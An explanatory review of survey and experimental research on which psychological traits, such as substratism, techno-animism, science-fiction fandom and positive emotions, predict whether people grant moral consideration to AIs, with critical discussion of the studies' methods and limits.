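# What psychological factors predict whether people grant moral consideration to artificial intelligences

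## What moral consideration of an AI means and how it is measured

Giving an AI moral consideration means treating its interests as mattering for their own sake, not just for their value to its owner or to society. Some people think it could be wrong in this sense to mistreat a robot or a chatbot, while others think a machine can never matter morally, however clever it gets. A small body of surveys and experiments, much of it published since 2021, examines why people differ. This research is about people's beliefs, so it cannot show whether any AI is conscious.

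Research in this field takes its terms from moral philosophy and social psychology. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, and a moral agent is a being that can itself do wrong. The review article *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* draws a similar distinction. Something can be one without being the other. For example, a newborn baby is a moral patient but not a moral agent, while people may blame a self-driving car for a crash without thinking that anyone owes the car anything.

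The moral circle is the set of beings to which a person or society gives moral consideration. *Our Perspective*, a statement of aims from the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, traces the idea to Lecky in 1869 and credits Singer with popularising it in 1981. The institute pictures the circle as a set of rings. People count the interests of beings in the innermost ring in full, discount those of beings further out, and ignore those of beings outside the rings. Real circles are less regular. Americans, for instance, give little thought to most birds but make an exception for the bald eagle, a national symbol. The circle someone reports may also differ from the one their behaviour implies.

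Sentience is the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as pleasure and pain. Mind perception means attributing thoughts, feelings or other mental capacities to a being, whether or not it has them. Psychologists often divide these capacities into cognitive ones, such as reasoning and self-control, and emotional ones. In *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*, a review of earlier studies, the psychologist Janet Pauketat (2021) found that people tend to attribute problem-solving and memory to machines, but not emotions. Seeing a mind in something does not always mean giving it moral consideration, since a person can believe that a lobster feels pain and still boil it.

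Research on this topic addresses two easily confused questions. The first is which AIs receive moral consideration. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) collected earlier findings that people give more consideration to machines that look human, appear to have emotions, protest aloud when someone harms them, or seem to act on their own. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) compares how people see a range of AIs. Participants rated a Tesla Full Self-Driving car highest among these AIs in moral agency, and held it about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

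The other question is which people grant moral consideration. To answer it, researchers keep the AI constant and compare respondents. Researchers can randomly assign people to read about a robot with or without feelings, but they cannot assign them a personality or an early interest in science fiction, so the evidence on this question is mostly correlational.

### Where the question came from

The Sentience Institute began in 2017 with farmed animals and added artificial sentience as a second focus in late 2020. Ladak (2021) explained in *2021 End of Year Summary* that nearly all sentient beings today are biological, but artificial ones may be much more common in the far future, and few if any other organisations had made their inclusion a priority. Harris (2021) warned in *The Importance of Artificial Sentience* that such beings might exist in vast numbers and that many might suffer.

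The institute's literature review of the same year showed how little researchers knew about public attitudes. Harris and Anthis found 294 relevant items, from books to conference papers. Philosophers and ethicists were lead authors on 82 of them, and psychologists on 20. Only five papers had surveyed people on whether artificial entities might warrant moral consideration in the future, and agreement ranged from 9.4% to 70%. No general trend was visible, because question wording varied and the samples were as different as students and members of the World Transhumanist Association. Harris and Anthis called for surveys on "a far wider range of predictors".

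A survey of that kind followed, which the Sentience Institute's 2022 summary presented as a way to understand "why certain people view these topics in the way that they do". The institute also suggested that the people most inclined to grant consideration might become the strongest supporters of AI rights and might be the most vulnerable to the ELIZA effect, the tendency, named after a 1960s chatbot, to read a mind into a program's replies. Claims of AI sentience were also in the news that year. In February 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, tweeted that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious", and Google later fired the engineer Blake Lemoine, who had claimed that its language model LaMDA was sentient.

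### The 2022 survey

For *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) recruited 300 US participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They dropped 17 who failed an attention check and analysed the remaining 283. The average age was 34, 60% were women and 68% were white. The group leaned liberal, averaging 2.96 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). The survey took place before ChatGPT was released, when participants interacted with AIs, or saw them in the media, a few times a year on average.

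The Sentience Institute wants every sentient being included in the moral circle, so it is not neutral on this question. But Pauketat and Anthis preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan and published their data and code, so sceptics can rerun the analysis.

Participants first read a definition of "Robots/AI" that covered anything intelligent that people have made or might make in the future, with or without a body. Its examples ranged from problem-solving programs and robots to brains copied into software. They then answered questions about their own traits and beliefs, their attitudes to technology and their emotions towards AIs, and after those, questions about moral consideration. The survey took about 19 minutes.

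Pauketat and Anthis asked about AIs as a group because they wanted to study attitudes towards AIs in the way that psychologists study attitudes towards a human outgroup. Most earlier studies had shown people one particular robot and assumed that the reaction would carry over to others. But the survey's definition covers both a chess program and a copied human brain, so two participants could give opposite answers only because they had different AIs in mind. The survey also left words like "rights" and "suffering" undefined, because the researchers wanted to capture ordinary understandings of them.

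The recruitment site also affects the results, at least the averages. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compared answers to the same questions, asked in late 2024, from 1,510 Americans on Prolific and 1,099 from a nationally representative panel. The Prolific group was more liberal and had more experience with AI, yet it showed less moral concern for AIs and saw less mind in them (40.6 against 45.6 out of 100). Demographic differences did not reliably account for the gaps. The averages from the 2022 survey are therefore poor estimates for the American public and may well be too low.

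### Seven measures

Pauketat and Anthis used seven measures of moral consideration. They used two of them twice, once to ask about the AIs of 2021 and once to ask about future AIs.

| Measure | Sample item | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind perception | How far AIs are capable of "having feelings" or "thinking analytically" | 0 to 100 | 36 (current AIs), 55 (future AIs) |
| Value of AI feelings | Whether the feelings of artificial beings are worth the same as human feelings | 1 to 7 | 1.9 (current), 3.2 (future) |
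| Moral expansiveness | Place each of 12 entities, among them a charity worker and a robot, in the inner circle, the outer circle, the fringes or outside | 0 to 36 | 17.3 |
| Moral exclusion | "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too" (reverse-scored) | 1 to 7 | 5.0 |
| Activism | "I would join an online campaign against the discrimination of robots/AI" | 1 to 7 | 2.7 |
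| Policy support | "No cruel punishment or treatment should be inflicted on completely autonomous robots/AI" | 1 to 5 | 2.5 |
| Donation | Give away any part of a $2 bonus | $0 to $2 | $0.29 |

To measure moral exclusion, which the paper also calls "scope of justice", the researchers asked participants to rate statements in favour of fairness to AIs. They then reversed the scores, so a high score means that a person excludes AIs.

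By these measures, the typical participant was more reluctant than hostile. Moral exclusion averaged one point above the midpoint, and policy support averaged half a point below it. Participants rated the value of current AIs' feelings near the bottom of the scale, but their answers about future AIs' feelings varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost two points on a seven-point scale. Pauketat and Anthis sorted participants by their answers and their emotions towards AIs into a generous group of 63, an intermediate group of 110 and an ungenerous group of 110. Choosing three groups was partly a judgement call, because one statistical criterion favoured two and another favoured eight. But the groups fell along a gradient, which suggests that people who would protect AIs and people who would not are the ends of a range, with many others in between.

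The wording of questions also affects how much moral consideration people report. In a nationally representative survey from 2021, the Sentience Institute found that about 75% of US residents agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 48% agreed that they deserve a place in the moral circle. Those questions specified that the AIs were sentient, while the fairness items in the Prolific survey left participants to decide that for themselves.

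### One attitude or several

To see whether the measures tapped a single attitude, Pauketat and Anthis ran an exploratory factor analysis on the 38 individual questions, leaving out the donation. The method looks for clumps of questions whose answers rise and fall together, and treats each clump as the sign of an underlying factor. A single factor fitted badly. On the Tucker–Lewis index, where values near 1 mean a good fit and researchers usually hope for at least 0.90, the one-factor model scored 0.50. Six factors did best, at 0.88:

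- **Practical consideration:** moral exclusion, activism, policy support and the value of future AIs' feelings.
- **Comfortable expansion:** concern for seven other beings, including a neighbour, a refugee, a murderer and a chicken.
- **Novel expansion:** concern for apple trees, robots and AIs.
- **Current emotion:** the feelings that participants saw in current AIs, and the value they gave them.
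- **Future emotion:** the feelings that participants expected in future AIs.
- **Cognition perception:** the thinking that participants saw in AIs, current and future alike.

Participants' ratings of how well AIs reason formed a single group across current and future AIs, but their ratings of how much AIs feel formed two groups, one for each period. Pauketat and Anthis concluded that researchers should always specify which AIs they mean, though their own survey did so only for mind perception and the value of feelings. Moral exclusion correlated more strongly with ratings of the value of future AIs' feelings (−.77) than with those for current AIs (−.59), so many participants may have been thinking of future AIs when they answered the questions about fairness.

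Pauketat and Anthis then grouped the six factors under three dimensions. Mind perception includes the two emotion factors and the cognition factor, psychological expansion includes the two factors about widening the circle, and practical consideration is a dimension of its own. This grouping is an interpretation, and they described the match as rough. A statistical model with only three factors scored 0.68, far worse than the six-factor model. The questions about where to place a robot or an AI in the moral circle also don't fit the grouping well, because they belonged about equally to novel expansion and practical consideration.

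Moral exclusion correlated −.81 with policy support, so the two measures share about two thirds of their variance and come close to measuring a single attitude. Moral exclusion correlated much more weakly with moral expansiveness (−.26, about 7% shared variance) and donation (−.15, about 2%).

The links are weak for mundane reasons. Only two of the 12 entities on the expansiveness scale were artificial, so the total mostly reflects how someone feels about the other ten, such as refugees, murderers and chickens. Participants could choose among five charities for the donation, and the two that received the most were Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund. A person could care a great deal about robots and have no obvious way to show it through a $2 donation.

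The strong links may also partly reflect a habit of agreeing with survey statements. The items analysed on fairness, activism and policy mostly favoured AIs, so someone with this habit would look considerate on all three. Pauketat and Anthis had also written three activism items worded in the opposite direction, such as one about signing a petition to protect people from harmful robots, but dropped them because people who agreed with the pro-AI items tended to agree with these too. They attributed this to possible confusion over the wording, but a habit of agreeing or a sincere wish to protect both people and AIs would produce the same pattern.

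Mind perception is the hardest of the outcomes to classify. Pauketat and Anthis (2022) counted it as a form of moral consideration, alongside support for AI rights. Other researchers treat it as a cause of moral consideration, and Pauketat herself has since separated the two. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) measured them as distinct outcomes, using the same fairness items for moral consideration but without reversing the scores, and described mind perception as something that facilitates moral consideration. The 2022 figures are consistent with that view. Participants who saw more mind in future AIs excluded AIs less, but the correlation of −.58 is much weaker than the one between exclusion and policy support. A trait that predicted mind perception in the 2022 survey may therefore be related only to what people think machines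 can do, and not to how they think machines should be treated.

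## Which traits and attitudes predicted moral consideration

People differ widely in how far they think fairness applies to AIs and in how much mind they expect future AIs to have. In their 2022 survey, Pauketat and Anthis tested sixteen traits and attitudes that might predict these differences, most of them drawn from research on how people treat animals and other human groups.

The table shows how each predictor related to two of the outcomes. Each figure is a standardised coefficient (β), the predicted change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other variables in the model stay the same. A negative figure for moral exclusion means that higher scores on the predictor went with more consideration for AIs. Bold figures remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

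| Group | Predictor | What a high scorer is like | Moral exclusion (β) | Future mind perception (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Future orientation | Considers the long-term effects of their actions | .05 | −.01 |
| | Construal level | Thinks in abstract terms, such as eating as "getting nutrition" | .00 | −.01 |
| Relational | Social dominance orientation | Prefers a society in which some groups dominate others | .02 | −.10 |
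| | Sci-fi fan identity | Sees being a science fiction fan as part of who they are | **−.36** | **.30** |
| Expansive | Human-centric norms | Thinks the people close to them put humans first | **.15** | −.03 |
| | Anthropomorphism | Attributes human-like mental capacities to nonhuman things | −.07 | .08 |
| | Global citizenship | Feels responsible for global issues | −.16 | .16 |
| | Openness to experience | Is unconventional and likes new experiences | .04 | .01 |
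| | Techno-animism | Believes that technological objects can have a spirit or life force | **−.38** | **.28** |
| Technological | Affinity for technology | Relates well to machines | −.04 | −.02 |
| | Substratism | Gives AIs less moral weight because they are not biological | **.48** | **−.30** |
| | Human–AI overlap | Sees humans and AIs as closely connected | **−.15** | **.18** |
| | Realistic threat | Fears that AIs will take jobs or resources | .06 | −.10 |
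| | Identity threat | Feels that AIs challenge what it means to be human | .01 | .13 |
| Affective | Positive emotions | Feels respect, admiration, compassion, awe and excitement towards AIs | **−.29** | **.19** |
| | Negative emotions | Feels disgust, contempt, anger, horror, fear and anxiety towards AIs | −.05 | −.01 |

These figures come from a hierarchical regression, which adds predictors in a fixed order. Pauketat and Anthis started with demographics, such as age, income and politics, and then added the five groups in the order of the table. Each group's figure includes only the variance (the differences between participants) that earlier groups left unexplained. For moral exclusion, demographics explained 13% of the variance. The perspective group added nothing, the relational group added 11 percentage points, the expansive group 21, the technological group 20 and the affective group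 5. The full model explained 70% of the variance in moral exclusion and 44% in future mind perception.

The order matters because the predictors overlap. If science fiction fans also tend to be low in substratism, any predictive power the two share is attributed to fan identity because it entered first. Pauketat and Anthis chose this order on the theory that people's emotions and attitudes to technology build on more general traits and beliefs. Each β comes from the step at which its predictor entered, so the table is not a strict ranking. The β for fan identity is not adjusted for substratism, whereas the β for positive emotions is adjusted for all the earlier groups of predictors.

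### The four strongest predictors

Substratism, techno-animism, sci-fi fan identity and positive emotions had the strongest and most consistent links with moral consideration. For example, participants who were one point higher on the seven-point substratism scale than otherwise similar participants scored an estimated 4.87 points lower on the 100-point scale of future mind perception (95% confidence interval about 3 to 7 points lower).

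Pauketat and Anthis offered several explanations for the link with sci-fi fan identity. Stories may persuade people that AIs matter, or lead them to identify with an artificial character and see things from its perspective. Fans may also identify with the technological futures where these characters live. The link might weaken if researchers described AIs in a less futuristic way, for instance as the next version of a home assistant, or if real AIs made science fiction seem less special. People who already find it natural to think of a robot as a person may also be more likely to become fans.

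Being a fan is different from consuming a lot of media about AIs. Pauketat and Anthis asked participants how often they had read or watched AI-related material in the past year and how often they interacted with AIs, then averaged the answers into one index. Higher scores predicted less moral exclusion (β = −.19) and more future mind perception (.19). The index entered the model with the demographics, so the estimates for fan identity control for it. Among people with the same index score, keener fans still tended to give AIs more consideration, which suggests that fan identity adds something beyond exposure. However, the index is a crude control for exposure because it combines watching films with using devices such as robot vacuums.

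Techno-animism was a more speculative choice. Scholars had traced it to the combination of Shinto beliefs and human-like social robots in Japan, and Pauketat and Anthis knew of no earlier study measuring it in adults. They expected it to matter because it resembles anthropomorphism and involves seeing life in technology. But their three-item scale is broader than its name suggests. Someone could agree with the item "The boundaries between humanity, nature, and technology are vague and interchangeable" because of pacemakers and brain implants, without believing that machines have spirits.

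Animist beliefs may also be linked to different views of robots in different cultures. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* describes two experiments in which people with stronger animist beliefs saw robots as more human-like. In the second experiment, animism was associated with placing robots closer to humans among Western participants, but with attributing mental capacities to robots among East Asian participants. Both results concern how people perceive robots, so the experiments do not test whether animists think people should treat robots better.

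Research on relations between human groups gave reason to expect that positive emotions would matter, since people's feelings towards a group predict how they treat it. Earlier research had also found that people with positive emotions towards robots were more willing to interact with them. Pauketat and Anthis suggested that evoking such emotions might increase moral consideration. But two of the five emotions in their index, respect and compassion, are already close to moral consideration. They defined compassion as a response to another's suffering that includes a motivation to help, so someone who feels it towards an AI has arguably already accepted it as a moral patient. Because the index combines all five emotions, it doesn't show whether awe or excitement alone would predict moral consideration as well.

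The Sentience Institute has continued to study some of these questions. Its *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) lists projects on the impacts of AI narratives and on spillover, in which a reaction to one being carries over to others, in interactions with robots in Japan. The work on narratives could help show whether stories change people's attitudes or whether fans already differed from other people. The Japanese project is relevant because of the theory about where techno-animism comes from, though Pauketat did not say whether it measures animist beliefs.

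### Predictors that did little

People high in social dominance orientation tend to show more racism and to rank humans further above animals, but the trait predicted neither of the two outcomes in the table. Scores averaged only 2.26 out of 7, so the sample contained few people who strongly favoured hierarchy. The trait also correlated only weakly with substratism (.16), and Pauketat and Anthis suggested that bias against AIs may be psychologically separate from a preference for hierarchy.

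Neither realistic threat nor identity threat had a clear relationship with moral consideration. Pauketat and Anthis suggested that AIs may seem harmless until something like an article about AIs replacing workers brings a threat to mind. They also tested for curved relationships, in case moderate threat led people to take AIs seriously while strong threat led to prejudice. Identity threat had a curved relationship with four outcomes and realistic threat with none. Future orientation, openness and negative emotions did not predict either outcome in the table.

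Anthropomorphism was a bigger surprise, given how much attention earlier researchers had paid to it. It predicted only how much mind participants saw in current AIs and how much they valued current AIs' feelings. Even these links may be partly circular, because the anthropomorphism scale includes the question "To what extent does the average robot have consciousness?", which is very similar to asking how far current AIs have feelings.

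The model also predicted moral expansiveness, the breadth of a person's moral circle, poorly. It explained 17% of the variance, or 7% after adjusting for the number of predictors, since a model with this many will explain some variance by chance. The adjusted figures for moral exclusion and future mind perception are 66% and 37%. Global citizenship (β = .23) and abstract thinking (β = .19) were the best predictors of moral expansiveness, while fan identity and techno-animism had almost no link with it. The best predictor of donations was a diet that restricts animal products, which is unsurprising because the most popular charities were about animals.

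### Age and politics

Younger participants generally gave AIs more consideration. When asked whether future AIs' feelings will be worth the same as human feelings, members of Generation Z (aged 18 to 25) averaged 3.6 out of 7, Millennials 3.3, Generation X 2.5 and Boomers 1.8. Generation Z and Millennials were also more willing to support AI rights.

Pauketat and Anthis had not planned this comparison, which included only 22 Boomers and did not adjust for other differences between the generations. In the regression, which controlled for income, politics and other demographics, age did not significantly predict moral exclusion. A single survey also cannot separate the effect of growing up in a particular period from the effect of getting older. The generations did not differ significantly in current mind perception, moral expansiveness or donations, which Pauketat and Anthis took as a hint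 that some aspects of moral consideration may be universal. But with so few older participants, they could easily have missed a real difference.

Conservatives excluded AIs somewhat more than liberals did (β = .17), but this result narrowly lost significance after the correction for multiple tests.

### How far to trust the results

These results are correlational, so they cannot show what causes what. A person might reject fairness for AIs because they are substratist, or they might agree with substratist statements because they have already decided, for some other reason, that AIs don't matter.

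A related problem is that some predictors and outcomes measure nearly the same thing. One item on the substratism scale is "artificial beings always count for less than humans". Someone who agrees with that has largely answered the later questions about whether fairness applies to AIs, so part of the β of .48 probably comes from measuring one attitude twice. The link with fan identity is smaller but more informative, because statements like "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan" don't mention AIs.

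A habit of agreeing with survey statements could also exaggerate some links and weaken others. People with this habit would agree that they are sci-fi fans, that technology blurs into nature and that fairness applies to AIs, which would exaggerate the links between moral consideration and both fan identity and techno-animism. They would also agree with most of the substratism items, which are hostile to AIs. That would make substratists look more considerate than they are and weaken the link between substratism and exclusion, so the habit is unlikely to have produced that link.

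Pauketat and Anthis shortened most of their scales to keep the survey short, and some of the short versions were unreliable. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent the items on a scale are with one another, and researchers usually look for at least .70. Substratism (.89), fan identity (.91), positive emotions (.84) and techno-animism (.77) met that standard. Identity threat (.50) and human-centric norms (.55) did not, and the two openness items correlated at only .39. Unreliable measures tend to hide real relationships, so the weak results for identity threat and openness are not good evidence that these traits don't matter. Low reliability does not explain the weak result for social dominance orientation, which had an alpha of .84.

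Pauketat and Anthis acknowledged that participants might have projected their own feelings onto AIs when judging what AIs can feel. They argued, however, that people are unlikely to form a personal attachment to AIs as a group, and that the study's questions about emotions didn't mention any specific capacities. This argument addresses fondness for a particular robot, but a general warmth towards AIs could still raise a person's scores on both positive emotions and moral consideration.

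### A check against the American public

A larger survey provides a partial check on these results. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports the first wave of the Sentience Institute's nationally representative survey, completed by 1,232 US adults in late 2021. The researchers recorded their predictions beforehand, and the public showed more consideration for sentient AIs than either they or forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected. Still, only about a quarter of people with an opinion agreed that the welfare of AIs is one of the most important social issues, and most thought that AIs should be subservient to humans. People also gave animals and the environment more consideration than sentient AIs.

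These levels may be somewhat inflated. Pauketat and colleagues recognised that participants might have agreed with statements out of habit or to look good, but were reassured because many also called AIs threatening and wanted them to be subservient. This is some evidence against a wish to look good but none against a habit of agreeing, since participants expressed those views by agreeing with statements too.

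The second wave followed in April and May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared the answers of 1,169 adults with those from 2021 and found significant changes on only nine of 93 measures. People saw more mind in current AIs, especially the ability to think analytically, and felt more threatened by them. They also showed more moral concern for animal-like companion robots. Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect and support for welfare standards both fell slightly, but not significantly. Pauketat later wrote that moral concern for AI welfare had "significantly increased" between the two waves, which is true of some measures but overstates the change across the full set. The late-2024 comparison with Prolific was part of the third wave, and the institute ran a fourth in 2025.

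In the 2021 wave of AIMS, techno-animism predicted moral consideration more strongly and consistently than anthropomorphism did, much as in the Prolific survey. AIMS measured techno-animism with two items, one of which was "Artificial beings contain a spirit." The evidence on human-centric norms was less consistent. On Prolific, people who thought that those close to them put humans first excluded AIs more. In AIMS, by contrast, people who thought that those close to them believed AIs cannot feel showed more moral concern for AIs. That measure had only one item, and Pauketat and colleagues declined to interpret the result.

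The survey measured exposure to AI, but not fan identity or emotions towards AIs. In 2021, people with more exposure scored higher on five of six measures of moral consideration, while owning a robotic or AI device predicted none of them. Pauketat and colleagues concluded that narratives and information may shape opinion more than ownership does. However, their exposure index again averaged a question about media with one about interacting with AIs, and the media question covered sources ranging from films to product descriptions. In the 2024 data, Pauketat and colleagues again found more moral concern among people with more exposure.

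AIMS also measured substratism with two statements from the longer scale: that artificial beings always count for less than humans, and that humans have the right to use them however they want. Both are moral judgements about AIs, so a link between this shorter measure and concern for AIs would be partly true by definition, even more so than with the full scale.

Concern for animals is a cleaner comparison because the questions don't mention AIs. In 2021, people who gave more moral consideration to animals and the environment also gave more to AIs, and vegans gave AIs more than meat-eaters did. The result for vegans is probably based on few people, since vegans made up only 0.5% of the national sample in 2024. The broader correlation is more convincing, although it could reflect either a general concern for other beings or a tendency to give high ratings to everything.

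In *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025) combined the first two waves to study what people expect of a future with widespread sentient AIs. Techno-animism predicted five of six forecasts, including that advocacy for AI rights will be necessary (β = .26) and that people will treat AIs cruelly (.19). Liberals gave slightly higher ratings on all six. A person can expect cruelty towards AIs without objecting to it, so these forecasts are not moral judgements. One question, about how important it would be to reduce the share of sentient AIs that are unhappy, comes closer to moral concern. Techno-animism (.15), anthropomorphism (.21) and seeing more mind in current AIs (.20) all predicted higher ratings on that question.

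These three predictors are hard to separate. Techno-animism correlated at .75 with anthropomorphism and .59 with mind perception. AIMS also measured anthropomorphism only with questions about machines, such as whether the average computer has "a mind of its own". People who say that an AI has a spirit may mostly mean that it has a mind.

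## Substratism, or bias against non-biological minds

Substratism predicted moral exclusion more strongly than anything else in the 2022 survey. Researchers modelled the idea on speciesism, which means giving a being less moral weight because of its species, such as thinking that a pig's pain matters less than an equal human pain. A substratist thinks that a digital mind's pain matters less because the mind runs on silicon.

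Whether someone is a speciesist or a substratist depends on why they disregard a being's interests. A person who eats pork because they believe pigs feel nothing is wrong about pigs, but is not a speciesist in this sense. Likewise, someone who disregards a chatbot's interests only because they believe it has none is not a substratist.

Not all definitions of substratism have kept to this. Ali Ladak and co-authors devised the first substratism scale for *Extending Perspective Taking to Nonhuman Animals and Artificial Entities*, which defined substratism as prejudice based on the material in which an entity's mind exists. This definition assumes that the entity has a mind. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) described substratism more loosely as the idea that AIs fundamentally count for less than biological intelligences. That description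 fits anyone who ranks AIs lower, whatever their reason.

The word "substratism" is older than the scales that measure this bias. O'Toole (2026), in *Word*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the word to a 2017 tweet about a talk on "anti-substratism" and whether machines can feel.

### From six questions to eight

Ladak and co-authors based their six questions on a speciesism scale from 2019, replacing animals with "artificial beings". They gave the questions to 273 Americans who read a story about an emulation, a software model of a scanned human brain. The emulation worked in a factory under unpleasant conditions until its owners shut it down as obsolete. People with higher substratism scores showed much less moral concern for emulations (r = −.67).

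The researchers asked one group to imagine the emulation's feelings, told another to stay objective and gave a third no instructions. Average substratism barely differed between the groups, ranging from 3.96 to 4.16 out of 7. This suggests that a brief exercise in empathy does little to change substratism, although participants found the story hard to believe (2.5 out of 5). *Extending Perspective Taking* called for more work on measurement. Pauketat and Anthis used the same six questions in 2022.

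*Substratism* (Ladak, Pauketat, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) introduced the new scale and reports five preregistered studies with 2,129 participants. In Study 1, the researchers cut a large pool of questions to eight and found that a single factor best explained the answers. Studies 2 and 3 confirmed the single factor with new samples. One score can therefore sum up a person's answers, but the single factor doesn't show whether that score reflects a prejudice or a belief about what machines can feel.

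In Studies 2 and 3, substratism correlated with perceived threat from AI and with how people interact with AI, but only weakly or not at all with other prejudices and their underlying causes. This fits the weak correlation (.16) between substratism and social dominance orientation in the 2022 survey. Few people in that sample favoured hierarchy, which could have hidden a stronger link, but the newer results make that less likely.

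Ladak and colleagues concluded that substratism has some psychological causes of its own. A sceptic could argue instead that it may be partly a factual belief about machines, since it has little connection to racism and speciesism, which both go with a preference for hierarchy. Its link with perceived threat is some evidence against this, because doubting that machines have feelings is not an obvious reason to feel threatened by them. Perceived threat did not predict moral exclusion in 2022, but it entered the regression in the same step as substratism, which would have hidden any influence it had through substratism.

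Studies 4 and 5 tested whether the scale predicts choices. People with higher scores were more likely to put humans and animals ahead of AIs in moral dilemmas and donations. Scores also predicted whether participants chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition. The scale therefore measures something that affects decisions, but not necessarily prejudice, since someone who merely doubted that AIs can feel would choose the same way.

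The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder publicised a much starker result in a July 2026 tweet, which O'Toole quotes. According to Hossenfelder, participants imagined exact digital copies of humans and pigs, with the same thoughts, memories and capacity for pain as the originals. When they had to choose which to protect, they valued one biological human as much as roughly 1,000 digital ones, and the ratio for pigs was the same. The matching ratios could mean that people value digital beings less by the same factor, whatever the species. But they could also come from the format of the question, for example if it offered a few round numbers as answers.

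### Robots that look exactly human

*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments on the same bias, testing how people would treat a robot indistinguishable from a human. In several of them, participants saw a photo of a real person, and the researchers told some of them that it showed an advanced robot, so any difference in ratings between the two groups came from the label.

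In the first experiment, 204 participants expected to feel less comfortable with the supposed robot than with the human (5.7 against 7.0 out of 10). In the second, 301 participants rated a pharmacy employee, with the same photo presented as either a human or a robot. The human scored 8.6 for having consciousness and a soul, and the supposed robot scored 1.7. In the third, 201 participants rated a health shop employee and again gave the supposed robot lower marks for service and for qualities such as empathy.

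De Freitas and colleagues argued that people deny robots these qualities because robots are not biological. In the third experiment, ratings of how much the employee was a living organism, together with ratings of consciousness and similar qualities, statistically accounted for the gap in service ratings. However, asking whether the employee is a living organism is almost the same as asking whether it is a robot. The analysis therefore can't separate the effect of biology from the effects of other differences, such as robots being manufactured.

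The fifth experiment tested whether the bias varies between people. Two days before the main survey, participants answered four questions, such as whether robots will always count for less than humans. The questions were adapted from the same speciesism scale that inspired the first substratism scale. Of the 610 people in the final sample, the 65% with higher scores on these questions rated the robot employee 1.3 points below the human on average. The others rated the two about equally.

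Another group in that experiment rated the employee as a human, then learned that it was a robot and rated it again. Their second ratings were as low as those of people who had known from the start, and their speciesism scores made no difference. De Freitas and colleagues suggested that even people with little bias may have disliked the deception.

These experiments mostly measured how people feel about being served by a robot, not whether they grant it moral consideration. The sixth measured moral concern directly. It tested whether people play down a robot's mind to avoid cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own values. Earlier research had similarly found that people saw an animal as less able to suffer when they thought of it as food.

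De Freitas and colleagues told 519 participants about robots that were indistinguishable from humans "both physically and mentally", but varied what happened to the robots. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, to what extent the robots could understand harm and how wrong it would be to mistreat them.

| What participants read | Understanding of harm | Moral concern |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the robots' fate | 47.2 | 51.1 |
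| The robots wear out naturally and die | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| The robots die from work in radioactive mines | 40.1 | 35.3 |

Mentioning death made little difference by itself, but the mining story reduced both ratings. The result fits the dissonance theory, though the experiment didn't measure discomfort and participants weren't using the robots themselves. They might have inferred from the story, without feeling any discomfort, that nobody would send a robot to die in a mine if it could understand what was happening. Lower ratings for understanding harm also accounted for only about a quarter to a third of the fall in moral concern.

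### Prejudice or doubt

People may value digital beings less because they doubt that such beings can feel, which is the main objection to calling all this prejudice. Researchers can describe an AI as identical to a human, but participants may not believe them. When De Freitas and colleagues interviewed people about perfectly humanlike robots, many said that being alive has value in itself and that robots would lack consciousness or a soul.

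An online experiment with 400 Americans tested which reason matters more. Participants read about digital humans, complete computer simulations of human bodies and brains, and were told explicitly that these would be able to suffer exactly as biological humans do. They then rated digital humans and chimpanzees on scales where 100 meant the same as for a typical human.

Despite the description, participants rated the digital humans' capacity to suffer at 54 on average, compared with 87 for chimpanzees. They rated harming a digital human at 44 and harming a chimpanzee at 84. Intelligence does not explain the gap, because participants thought digital humans were more intelligent than chimpanzees.

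Next, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o tried to persuade each participant, over four rounds of conversation, that harming one of these beings is as bad as harming a typical human. Among people who discussed digital humans, the average harm rating rose from 44 to 57, and the rating for capacity to suffer rose from 54 to 64. Participants saw their first answers at the end and could change them, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted without being persuaded.

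The researchers concluded that doubt about sentience was the main reason for the low concern. Their figures support this, but only narrowly. Across both kinds of being, each extra point for capacity to suffer was associated with 0.65 extra points for the wrongness of harm. Digital humans scored about 34 points below chimpanzees on capacity to suffer, which would account for about 22 of the 40 points between them on harm. Substratism could explain some of the remainder. This is also a correlation, so some people may have rated digital beings' capacity to suffer low because they already cared little about them.

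The researchers also estimated how much of the persuasion worked by changing beliefs about suffering. For chimpanzees, they attributed a 5.9-point rise in harm ratings to these changed beliefs, but the ratings rose by only 3.7 points in total. For digital humans, they attributed 0.6 points of a 12.5-point rise. The 5.9 and 0.6 may have been swapped, in which case changed beliefs about suffering explain about half of the rise for digital humans rather than about a twentieth.

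*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* (Ladak and Caviola, 2025) reports experiments in which 3,455 participants attributed very little consciousness even to imagined AIs that matched humans in behaviour, appearance and functioning. De Freitas and colleagues found that such beliefs affect how comfortable people are with robots. In their fourth experiment, 200 people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Those who heard that robots could were more comfortable with the idea of a shop staffed by robots (5.1 against 3.9 out of 10).

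In a talk abstract in the meeting programme *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (EASP, 2026), the substratism researchers argued that people's low concern for humanlike AIs "may be substratism". In the abstract of their journal article, they treat the low concern as substratism without that qualification.

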